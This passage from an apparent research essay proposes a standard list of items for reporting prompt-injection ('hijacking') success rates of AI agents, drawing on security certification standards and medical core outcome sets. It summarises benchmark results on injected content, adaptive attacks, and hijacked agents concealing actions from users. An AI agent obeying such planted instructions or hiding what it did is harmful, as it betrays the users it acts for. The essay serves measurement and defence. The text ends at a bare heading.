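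An average attack success rate for an AI agent has the same flaw. A rate of 2% could mean that every kind of attack works occasionally, or that one kind in 50 always works and the rest never do. CAISI found that success rates varied widely between the malicious tasks in its tests, and recommended reporting each task separately because the tasks' consequences differ so much.

Reporting the worst type would also make repetitive attacks distort the results less. If 5,000 of 7,000 successful injections rely on one trick, the worst-type rate depends on how well that trick works, not on how often the attack program found it. ISO/IEC also defines a rate for genuine users whom the scanner wrongly flags as attackers, which serves a similar purpose to benign utility in AgentDojo.

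ISO/IEC states the precedent's limits. An error rate above zero proves only that a type of attack can succeed, and a more skilled tester might get a higher rate. Rates from similar tests are "not necessarily comparable", and different laboratories may not be able to reproduce them. The method also needs agreed types of attack. Testers can usually say whether a fake finger is gelatine or silicone, but injection techniques overlap, as the competing classifications show. If developers had to report the worst type today, their answers would depend on how each of them drew the boundaries between types.

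### Grading the attacker's effort

ISO/IEC borrows its idea of an attacker's ability from Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. A separate standard, ISO/IEC (2020), connects the two and has a section on minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for biometric products. Common Criteria evaluators check whether an attack works and score how hard it was, using five factors that EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists as time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment.

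GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives the range of points for four of these factors in the general method:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1, under a week | 19, over six months |
| Expertise | 0, no special skill | 8, several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0, public information | 11, critical secrets |
| Window of opportunity | 0, unlimited | 10, difficult |

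On this scale, copying a published injection into an email would score 1 point. An attack that took several experts more than six months, using only public information and with unlimited attempts, would score 27. Neither score includes equipment. An agent vulnerable to the first attack is much less secure than one vulnerable only to the second, yet both attacks could have the same success rate once someone had developed them.

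The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of reusing it, which can be trivial once someone has published a script, and then adds the two scores. For hijacking, it would be more useful to keep them separate. Finding a new attack on a strong agent may take a specialist weeks, but anyone can paste the result into an email. CAISI's attacks worked in environments they weren't written for without being adapted to them, which suggests that reuse often takes little effort.

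Testers can also hold effort constant. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, defines the skill levels of evaluators, estimates the work for each task and standardises the report. Two agents would be much easier to compare if testers of similar skill had attacked each for the same number of days.

Effort labels would make the published results for Opus 5 less confusing:

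| Test of Opus 5 | Effort directed at this model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, auto mode | None, since the attacks were optimised on Opus 4.7 | 0 of 720 attempts |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | 2.0% of attacks succeed |
| Rehberger, auto mode | One specialist designed an attack for this product | 10 of 15 runs |

Effort can't explain the whole range, because the tests also differed in their tasks and Rehberger reported on an attack he already knew could work. But a reader who saw the middle column would not mistake the zero for a prediction of how specialists would do.

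Nasr and colleagues might object that grading defences by attacker effort is too lenient on weak ones. They assumed attackers with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could work at all, and they argue that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors offers no real security. That is the right standard for someone who claims to have solved prompt injection. But a company choosing an email assistant needs to know which agent takes the most effort to hijack, since every available agent will fail against a determined enough attacker. Reporting how often attacks succeed at two or three fixed levels of effort, including a high one, would answer both questions.

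The existing scales would need changes to work for AI agents. They measure time in weeks and months of human work, whereas an automated attacker can make thousands of attempts overnight. The number of attempts and the cost of computing would measure its effort better than elapsed time. GlobalPlatform also notes that current practice doesn't really consider attacks in several parts. Rehberger's attack was one of these, and each step looked harmless, so a score for any single step would have missed the danger of the whole attack.

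## A draft minimum list for hijacking results

Readers need to know more about a hijacking rate than the attacker's effort. A Delphi organiser would collect the other things they need to know into a long list before the first round. The 12 items below are a draft of such a list, for a panel to rate and change. No developer or standards body has agreed to them. They come from published proposals and benchmarks, which differ widely. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of attacks on agents and 11 benchmarks, and found that the mixture of metrics limited comparison.

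Four of the items are outcomes and eight are reporting conditions. An outcome, such as the attack success rate, can change when the agent gets better or worse. A reporting condition, such as the number of scenarios, is a fact about the test that readers need to interpret the outcome. In medicine, core outcome sets list the outcomes, and guidelines such as CONSORT cover most of the conditions. A hijacking list probably needs both, because Opus 4.8 had browser rates of 31.5% and 0.5% in tests that differed only in their safeguards.

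### Scope

The draft covers agents that read material from outsiders and can act through tools. It would apply whenever a developer releases a new model or agent. It excludes direct injections, jailbreaks, and chatbots without tools.

The draft would count any unintended, harmful action that an outsider causes through material the agent encounters. This would include two kinds of attack that are harder to classify. In Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, the agent never followed an outsider's instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes attacks in which the planted text gives the agent reasons to make a harmful choice within the user's own task. For example, an agent asked to pick a supplier might read a false notice that all suppliers but one have closed.

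The panel would also have to decide whether the list applies to models or products. Zhu and Cai argue that a result applies to a configured system, which consists of the model, its harness, the environment, and the person or organisation that delegates the work. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools.

Changing the harness alone can change the result considerably. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, using a simple harness in which the model enters one command at a time. It then replayed attacks that had succeeded there in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model and task the same. Only 102 of the 456 replays (22%) succeeded. Model output varies between runs, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second run in the original harness, and the change of harness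 may not explain the whole drop.

The draft would therefore require results for each product as sold and, if other companies can build on the model, for the model in one published harness. Developers might object that they can't answer for their customers' set-ups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility shared among developers, deployers, toolmakers and users. That is a good reason not to expect one figure from developers to cover every use of a model, but they can still test their own products.

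### What counts as a success

Nguyen and colleagues scored every run in two ways. Automatic checks looked for concrete traces of an attack, such as a stolen file or a changed password. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, also read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced what the agent did. Without defences, the two methods gave these attack success rates:

| Model | Language model as judge | Automatic checks |
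|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| Average of all 19 models | 19.6% | 15.4% |

According to the judge, GPT-5.4 was much harder to hijack than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, but according to the automatic checks it was easier. The ranking of the two Claude models also reverses. Neither method is always stricter, so a reader can't correct for the difference.

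The judge was not very reliable. It tended to miss hijacks, and its agreement with human reviewers was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A committee of three models from different companies reached 0.92.

Other tests define success differently. *AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful once it gets past the filter, whether or not the model obeys it. Dziemian and colleagues also required concealment in most scenarios. Jailbreaking research has the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers couldn't always reproduce published success rates. One reason is that some studies count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require the answer to achieve the harmful goal.

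Studies can differ in their attackers as well as their scoring. INFUSE draws its attacks from a set of 56 scenarios. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method from a study of 14 models. Even if both studies scored hijacks the same way, a hijack rate against prepared attacks would not measure the same thing as a rate against an attacker that adapts.

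Testers also have to decide whether to count attacks that the agent never encountered, perhaps because it didn't open the page that contained them. *MetaPI* (2026) reports one rate that includes these attacks and another that leaves them out. If an agent encounters 60 of 100 planted attacks and obeys six, the first rate is 6% and the second is 10%. The second is a better measure of the model's resistance because the first also depends on how often the agent encounters the attacks.

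The draft would count an attack as successful when the harmful action happens, checked by code wherever possible. Attacks the agent never encountered would stay in the total. Developers could add other definitions of success. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a study of direct injections in customer service, is a model for this. It gives a primary measure of success and then a stricter one, so readers can see how much the results depend on the definition.

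### The four outcomes

| Outcome | What it tells a reader | How to measure it | Cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, per attempt and per scenario | How long the agent resists a persistent attacker | Repeat the attack in every scenario | High | Developers: a real service would block the attacker long before 100 tries |
| Task success with and without attack | What the security costs in usefulness | Run the same user tasks with and without injections | Moderate | Developers of cautious agents: stopping can be the right response |
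| Most severe action achieved | How much damage a hijack can do | Grade each successful attack on a fixed scale | Low once a scale exists | Deployers: the damage depends on the permissions they set |
| Share of hijacks hidden from the user | Whether victims would find out | Check the agent's final reply after each hijack | Low to moderate | Testers: users may notice in other ways, such as from a log |

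*BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, provides the strongest case for reporting results at several numbers of attempts. Each attack began with a fixed injection, which an attack program then revised for up to 64 attempts. For four of the agents, the table gives the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded. The last two columns split the results by whether the attacker wanted to change the agent's answer or something in an application.

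| Agent's model | Fixed injection | Within 64 attempts | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the best result against the fixed injections, with about five successful attacks compared with 21 for Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise its attacks, it succeeded against GPT-5.5 more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. A buyer who saw only the fixed-injection results would have chosen the wrong model for resisting a persistent attacker.

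"Attempt" needs a definition too. In *BrowseSafe++*, each revised injection is an attempt. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, an attempt is a separate round of optimising and testing an attack, which can involve many queries. *AutoPI* plots the per-scenario rate against the attack budget, which avoids relying on one arbitrary budget. The draft's three points are a simpler version of that curve, and Anthropic has already published them for one benchmark.

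Testers can save money by stopping at the first success in each scenario, as *BrowseSafe++* did, but this distorts the per-attempt rate. Suppose a test allows up to 64 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and attempts always succeed in half the scenarios and never in the rest. If testers make all 64 attempts in each scenario, the per-attempt rate is 50%. If they stop at the first success, they record 50 successes in 3,250 attempts, or 1.5%. The per-scenario rate is 50% either way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers report their stopping rules.

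Making every attempt would take a developer 80,000 runs per model, with 100 scenarios on each of four surfaces, 100 attempts per scenario, and safeguards on and off. Nguyen and colleagues made 26,220 runs without defences to test all 19 of their models. Only automated attackers could work on this scale, so developers would need to report human red-teaming separately, with fewer attempts.

The list includes task success because an agent could avoid hijacking by refusing every task. Outright refusal is rare in practice, at no more than 1% of attacked runs for any model in INFUSE, but agents can become less useful without refusing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest attack success rates, but its task success fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them.

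The same defence can affect task success very differently across models. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings about injections to the instructions of five models and tested them on a set of especially effective attacks. Average attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task success rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. The developer of either model could have published the same kind of security improvement, but customers would need the change in task success to know whether the product still worked.

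The draft would use AgentDojo's definition of task success, which doesn't count runs where the agent was also hijacked, because few users would call a task successful if the agent had also leaked their files. According to INFUSE's judge, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and was hijacked in 26.3%. These add up to 120.6%, so it must have done both in at least 20.6% of runs. Under AgentDojo's definition, GPT-5 could have scored at most 73.7%.

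Severity is harder to standardise. INFUSE sorts attacks into five types of harm, including data theft and corrupting the system, but doesn't rank them. As a starting point, a panel could rate a scale with four grades:

1. The agent gives the user a false or altered answer.
2. It changes something that the user can undo.
3. It sends out private data, spends money or does something else that is hard to reverse.
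4. It gives the attacker lasting control.

The *BrowseSafe++* results support separating the first grade from the rest. Attackers changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers 2.4 times as often as Sonnet 5's, but when they tried to change an application, they succeeded more than ten times as often with Gemini as with Sonnet. The order of the grades is still debatable, since a false answer about a drug dose could do more harm than a leaked calendar. Affected people should help set the order.

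The last outcome, concealment, matters most to people who would otherwise never learn of an attack. Gray Swan's 2026 competition combined hijacking and concealment in one measure, but reporting them separately would be more informative. A developer would report how often attackers hijacked the agent, then how many of those hijacks left no sign in its final reply.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring process as well as outcomes. Process measures, such as how often an agent breaks its constraints and how complete its records are, help engineers find out why an attack worked. The draft omits them because a minimum list has to stay short and a buyer mainly needs to know what happened.

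### The eight reporting conditions

| Condition | What it tells a reader | Cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for counting a success, and the checker's error rate | What the percentage is a percentage of | A sample of runs checked by hand | Testers: a new rule breaks the link with their earlier results |
| Surfaces tested | Which uses the result applies to | Little to state, much more to test them all | Developers with many products |
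| Results with safeguards on and off | Whether the model or its protections stopped the attack | Twice as many runs | Developers: customers never use the unprotected version |
| Attacker's type, access and effort | How hard the test was | Little to state, a lot to hire skilled people | Testers: the details could reveal their methods |
| Number of scenarios and margin of error | How far luck could explain the result | Almost none | Developers with small tests |
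| Exact version and settings | Whether the result applies to the product on sale | Almost none | Developers whose products change every week |
| Previous model's result on the same test | Whether the agent has improved | Twice as many runs | Developers whose new model does worse |
| Who designed, ran and paid for the test | Who had an interest in the result | Almost none | Outside testers bound by confidentiality |

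Government testers support most of these items. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of government testers, proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of a test, its method, the system and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It would let them withhold details that could help attackers. The draft likewise requires a description of the attacker but not the text of the attacks.

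A developer can meet the margin-of-error requirement in a few words. In ISED's example, a model passes 83 of 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. *DefenseComposer* (2026) notes that no successes in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%. Another method, the rule of three, gives 7.5%, so a developer should also publish the raw counts for readers to do their own calculation.

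Margins of error can keep readers from overinterpreting a ranking. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested 22 models on office tasks and published a 95% margin beside every rate. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against GPT-6 Astra (±3.8 points) and 10.0% against Claude Opus 5 (±4.2). Gray Swan's test had found the opposite order, with 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5. PromptArmor's 2.4-point difference is smaller than either margin, so it isn't good evidence that Astra is safer. It does suggest that Opus 5's clear lead on Gray Swan's attacks may not extend to others. PromptArmor is a security company that advertises its high success rates against leading models, so readers should also know who ran the test.

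Settings can matter as much as the model. Nguyen and colleagues warn that Sonnet 4.6's low rate of 3.2% in INFUSE doesn't indicate resistance, because a spending limit cut the runs short and an agent that is stopped before it acts can't be hijacked. *MetaPI* records such details thoroughly. It files each result under a code computed from the attack, the defence, the models, the system prompt and the limit on steps, so results obtained under different settings get different codes. A system card could print a short version of that record.

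A single average success rate may not be enough to describe the attacker. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that jailbreak researchers report the success rate of every variant of an attack, the best and average rates, and the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeds. It notes that anyone who reports the best rate already has the data for the other figures. Developers could report the same figures for hijacking with little extra work, at least until testers agree on types of attack.

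### Two system cards compared with the draft

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, show how far current reporting is from the draft list. They are at opposite ends of the range of detail. The ratings for Opus 4.8 are based on VentureBeat's account of the card, so "absent" in that column means that VentureBeat doesn't mention the item. The ratings for GPT-5.5 apply to the card's section on prompt injection.

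| Item | Opus 4.8 (detailed) | GPT-5.5 (brief) |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | | |
| Success rate at stated attempts | Reported | Partly: a score without a definition |
| Task success with and without attack | Absent | Absent |
| Most severe action | Absent | Absent |
| Hijacks hidden from the user | Absent | Absent |
| **Reporting conditions** | | |
| Rule for counting a success | Absent | Absent |
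| Surfaces | Reported: four | Reported: one |
| Safeguards on and off | Reported | Absent |
| Attacker | Partly: type and tries, but not time spent | Partly: known attacks |
| Scenarios and margin of error | Partly: 129 browser environments, no margin | Absent |
| Version and settings | Partly: model and reasoning setting | Partly: model only |
| Previous model on the same test | Reported | Reported |
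| Who ran the test | Partly: names the supplier of one attack tool | Absent |

In the detailed card, four items are reported, four are partly reported and four are absent. In the brief card, the counts are two, three and seven. The cards differ almost entirely in the reporting conditions. Of the four outcomes, both cover only the success rate, so an organiser who built a long list from system cards alone would miss the other three. The developer may still have measured an item marked "absent". Zhu and Cai consider incomplete denominators a typical weakness of developers' own reports, and most of the missing conditions involve this weakness.

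OpenAI's more recent cards would do better. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, describes an adaptive attacker, states the number of attempts and names an outside source of attacks.

### If the list had to be short

Twelve items may be too many for a minimum. One way to shorten the list is to keep an item only if there is a documented case in which leaving it out would have misled a buyer. Six items pass that test clearly:

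- *Success rate per scenario at fixed numbers of attempts.* GPT-5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 against one fixed injection and much worse within 64 attempts.
- *Task success with and without attack.* Haiku 4.5's low attack success rate came with a large loss of usefulness.
- *The rule for counting a success.* GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B changed places when the scoring method changed.
- *Surface.* Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding environment but not on a graphical interface.
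- *Safeguards on and off.* They account for the whole difference between Opus 4.8's two browser rates.
- *The attacker.* Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted most known attacks but few of the new ones.

Safeguards would probably be the most contested of the six, so a panel might need to make that item conditional.

Three of the remaining items (the number of scenarios, the version and the name of the tester) are so easy to report that they could go in a standard heading above every result. Including the previous model's result takes more work, but developers could reduce it by running the older model on only a sample of the new scenarios.

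Severity and concealment are the hardest outcomes to leave out, because affected people would be most likely to ask for them. But no severity scale for hijacking yet has good evidence that it measures what it should, and few tests check what the agent tells its user. Prinsen and colleagues found that 81% of their specialists wanted both such evidence and feasibility before an instrument entered a core set. A hijacking panel could treat severity and concealment as rheumatologists treated fatigue, asking developers to report them whenever possible until testers have tried out ways to measure them.

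## Whether developers would use an agreed list

Asking developers to report severity and concealment "whenever possible" might achieve little. Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, found that only 4 of the 19 sampled trials published since 2007 reported fatigue, although OMERACT had recommended it. Researchers had probably planned some of those trials before the recommendation. But neither the American nor the European rheumatology organisation had added fatigue to the official core set, and trials reported the outcomes in that set much more often.

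### Rheumatoid arthritis, the usual success case

The World Health Organization and an international league of rheumatologists ratified the core set in 1994. Kirkham and colleagues checked 350 trials to see how many reported all of it. These are the results for trials shorter than a year:

| Treatment | Full set reported, up to 1994 | Full set reported, after 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that slow the disease | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
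| Drugs that relieve symptoms | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Biologic drugs | No trials | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Rehabilitation | 0 of 47 | 1 of 27 (4%) |

Reporting improved most in drug trials and hardly at all in rehabilitation trials. Many people running non-drug trials were not rheumatologists, and one told the researchers that the outcomes weren't very relevant to rehabilitation.

Longer trials also had to include X-rays, which are expensive to take and to read reliably. After 1994, only 9 of 17 long trials of disease-slowing drugs reported the full set. Across all the drug trials, seven failed to report the full set because they left out the X-rays. The nearest equivalent in the hijacking draft is the success rate within 100 attempts, so a panel that wanted full compliance might require fewer attempts.

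Later studies found that the improvement lasted. *Industry funding was associated with increased use of core outcome sets* (Kirkham, Bracken and colleagues, 2019) examined 341 trials from registries around the world. In the decade to 2019, just over 80% of trials with published results had measured the full set. Researchers planned to measure it in 80% of trials with industry funding and 60% of the others.

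Use of the core set probably rose partly because drug regulators endorsed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so in 1996 and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 1998, and use rose soon afterwards. Companies need these agencies' approval to sell a drug, so they have reason to measure what the agencies recommend. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rheumatology organisations behind the core set also informed the agencies' guidance and were promoting the set at the same time.

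### How other core sets have fared

Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, searched for studies of how often trials used any of 337 published core outcome sets, and found such studies for only 17. For 11 of these, studies reported the share of trials that measured the full set, which ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. For eight of the 11, at least one study put that share at 20% or lower.

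Some of these figures understate how often researchers use the sets. The 3% for a spinal cord injury set comes from a count that began with trials from 1946, about 60 years before the set existed. Researchers can also use a set without citing it. According to *Citation analysis did not provide a reliable assessment*, 100 of the 350 arthritis trials measured the full set, but only 25 cited it.

The most discouraging result has the same problem. *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials* (Matvienko-sikar, Avery and colleagues, 2022) examined 95 trials in the five journals that COMPare had checked. None reported using a full core set, and 93 (98%) didn't report using one at all. But the researchers could find a relevant set for only 31 of those 93. They also compared outcomes in 39 pairings of a trial with a core set, and in 9 of them the trial's outcomes matched every core outcome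 at least partly. The trials had therefore ignored core sets less often than the 98% suggests, though full use was still uncommon.

Developers are likely to use only part of a hijacking list. Among trials of opioids for chronic pain, 99% measured pain but only 7% measured how well patients got on with other people, although both were in the core set. Developers could similarly publish the attack success rate, which they already measure, and leave severity and concealment blank.

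A shorter list might help, but the evidence is mixed. Hughes and colleagues found no relationship between a set's length and its use. *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake* used trial registries to compare the uptake of two newer sets. Among trials registered after the relevant set came out, 12 of 19 on the skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa planned to measure the full set, but none of 24 on the lung disease bronchiectasis did. The length of the bronchiectasis set, which has 18 outcomes, may not fully explain this, because only one of the 24 trials planned to measure even the five priority outcomes.

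### Why researchers leave them out

Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues also surveyed the researchers behind the 95 trials, and 31 replied. When asked about barriers to using core sets, 68% chose researchers' preference for their own outcomes, 61% chose lack of awareness of the sets, and 16% chose the cost of measurement. The low response rate makes these percentages rough.

*In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators that influenced chief investigators’ use* (Hughes, Williamson and Young, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people who had led British trials for which a core set existed. Seven had used the full set, three had used part of it and three had used none of it. Several worried about giving patients more questionnaires to fill in. Some described "territory", meaning that researchers who have developed their own measures resent a set that leaves them out. Others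 said that nobody from their specialty had helped develop the set.

Organisers could tell every major developer about an agreed list in an afternoon, but persuading developers to look beyond their own tests would be harder. OpenAI has its own automated attacker and Anthropic its own browser test, and each company can use these to track its progress from one model to the next. Developers would probably resist a list less than a compulsory benchmark if they could keep their own tests and report the same outcomes. Their results would be somewhat less comparable, though, because the attacks would still differ.

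An outcome may also lack an agreed measure. *Core outcome sets and trials of nutrition and metabolism interventions* describes the CONCISE project, whose participants considered infection an essential outcome but failed to agree on how to measure it. A hijacking list could likewise include severity without an agreed way to measure it.

### Funders, registries, journals and regulators

Medicine has four main ways of encouraging researchers to use core sets:

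- *Funders* can recommend them to applicants. Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme did so, and 38% of the researchers who submitted their own proposals between 2012 and 2015 searched for a set. Searching for a set is a much weaker test than using it.
- *Registries* can point researchers to them before a trial begins. According to SONG Initiative's *Trials registries and networks*, the ISRCTN registry tells researchers to consult COMET, and the SPIRIT guidance on writing protocols encourages them to include any relevant core set.
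- *Journals* can ask authors to use a set or explain why they didn't. COMPare's experience suggests that this works only if editors enforce it.
- *Regulators* can recommend the same outcomes in their own guidance. But *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance* found relevant FDA or EMA guidance for only 38 of 98 recent sets.

Regulators can also reduce the use of a core set by disagreeing with each other. Only 45% of hip and knee osteoarthritis trials used the core set, and use had fallen over time. Hughes and colleagues suggest that inconsistent recommendations from regulators may have contributed.

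Registries also make it easy to check whether trials use an agreed outcome set. Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson (2017), in *A methodological approach for assessing the uptake of core outcome sets*, tested this on 273 drug trials for rheumatoid arthritis. They estimated uptake at 77% from registry entries alone, close to the 81% they found by also looking at results. A public page showing which of the agreed hijacking outcomes each developer had reported for each model would allow the same kind of check, and one person could maintain it.

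### Rival lists

Researchers who want to use a core set may find several. Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues found that 9 of the 31 trials with a relevant set had more than one. Some conditions have one set for research and another for routine care. *Core Outcome Sets For Research And Core Outcome Sets For Routine Care* (Kearney, Gorst and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 such cases, in which the two sets typically shared six outcomes.

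Researchers have proposed a minimum outcome set for all cancer surgery trials because the field already has so many separate sets. *Protocol for a novel approach* describes this "meta-core outcome set", which would leave the existing sets in place. It could reduce duplication if researchers adopt it, but otherwise it will only add to the number of sets.

AI testing already has competing reporting formats, even without an agreed list for hijacking. A developer can choose between Zhu and Cai's six items, the list for robots, VERSIO-AI, Evaluation Cards and the Evals-Consensus guidance. The organisers could avoid adding a complete rival by writing their list as a supplement to one of these. The existing format would cover the general details of a test, and the supplement would cover only the hijacking outcomes and conditions.

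### STREAM, the closest precedent in AI

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, could host such a supplement. Its 28 criteria cover six areas: the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they ran the model, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. Several criteria match conditions in the hijacking draft, including the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of test items and the margin of error. STREAM doesn't specify which tests a developer should run, so it is closer to medicine's CONSORT guideline than to a core outcome set.

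Its developers used a much quicker process than a Delphi. Three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then scored two model reports with a near-final version, which exposed unclear wording. The paper describes no vote, so readers can't tell whether the company experts supported every criterion or only commented on the draft.

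Two of STREAM's rules would suit reports on hijacking well. The first lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for it in the report. Under the second, information counts only if it appears in the model report itself. OpenAI's hijacking results for the GPT-6 family were spread over several documents, and a buyer could easily have missed the one for Luna.

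*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some of the required information, and for eight of those, at least one gave all of it. No report gave any of the information required by the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

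No company came close to combining its rivals' best practices. The best-reported test in the o3 document at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Claude document and 5 of 19 in the Gemini document. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve a good deal just by copying one another.

One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported scores from a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

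These results provide a baseline, like the arthritis trials from before 1994, because all three reports came out before STREAM. They don't show whether developers use it. Reed and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise on newer reports, which would show whether a voluntary standard changes what AI companies publish. The three researchers also helped to write STREAM, but they limited the effect of their own views by sending their ratings to the companies and considering any objections before publication.

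STREAM describes itself as fairly easy to extend to other subjects, including cybersecurity. Extending it to hijacking would take more work, because the current version covers fixed sets of questions and excludes red-teaming.

### Government guidance stops short of hijacking

Government institutes have agreed on some general rules for testing AI. In early 2026, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests (NIST AI 800-2) for public comment. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's role as developing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

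The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science used the draft as a starting point for its own guidance, *Best Practice*, which was completed in July 2026. The network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes red-teaming, tests of safeguards and tests of agents, although the network says many of its practices apply to agent tests. A hijacking test is usually both a red-team test and an agent test, so both exclusions usually apply to it.

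Some of the advice would still improve hijacking results. The network tells evaluators to run several trials of each item, record whether safeguards were on, report uncertainty, and check automated judges against human ones. It also says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts may need to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

The same reasoning supports letting attackers adapt to each agent. Testers could attack each agent differently and still compare them fairly if they use one rule for success and put the same effort into attacking each one.

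The network has been less successful at agreeing on how evaluators should present results. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that members consider templates an effective way to make tests transparent. But participants at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 couldn't agree on how flexible a template should be, given the range of tests it might have to cover. This disagreement is a worse sign for a universal form than for a hijacking list, which only has to cover one kind of test.

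The gap may narrow. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which followed a meeting in Seoul in July, said that the network's members would work on further guidance, particularly on agents. A hijacking panel could offer them a draft. If ten government bodies adopted the list, it would have some of the authority that the FDA and EMA gave the arthritis set, but not all of it, because developers don't need the network's approval to sell an agent.

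### Laws and purchasing contracts

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address severe risks from advanced models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that all three require developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally. As of December 2026, none appears to require developers to publish prompt injection success rates, let alone in a common format.

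Hijacking could still come up in these reports. An agent that writes code inside an AI company may read web pages and have access to valuable systems, so an outsider who hijacked it could do serious damage. But customers might never see the results, so a law that requires a risk report doesn't necessarily give them a figure they can compare. Maheshwari and colleagues, for example, recommend some insider-threat indicators mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

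The European code may be the easiest to build on. According to the international network, it requires tests of models to be valid and reproducible. A developer that had to show that a hijacking result met those requirements would need to state most of the conditions in the draft. Regulators could refer to an agreed list in guidance without a new law, much as the drug agencies did.

Large buyers could act sooner. A bank choosing an email assistant for 50,000 staff could consider only suppliers that reported the six best-supported items for the exact product on offer. It could also require new results after any major change to the product. Government departments could put the same terms in their tenders. A small firm buying a standard subscription lacks that bargaining power, so it would benefit only if the large buyers' contracts allowed suppliers' answers to be made public.

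If a developer leaves a line blank, government institutes can also test the model themselves and publish the result, as the organisers of the 2026 competition did for 13 named models. A developer may prefer to fill in the line if it knows that someone else will publish the result anyway.

### Reasons for a developer to refuse

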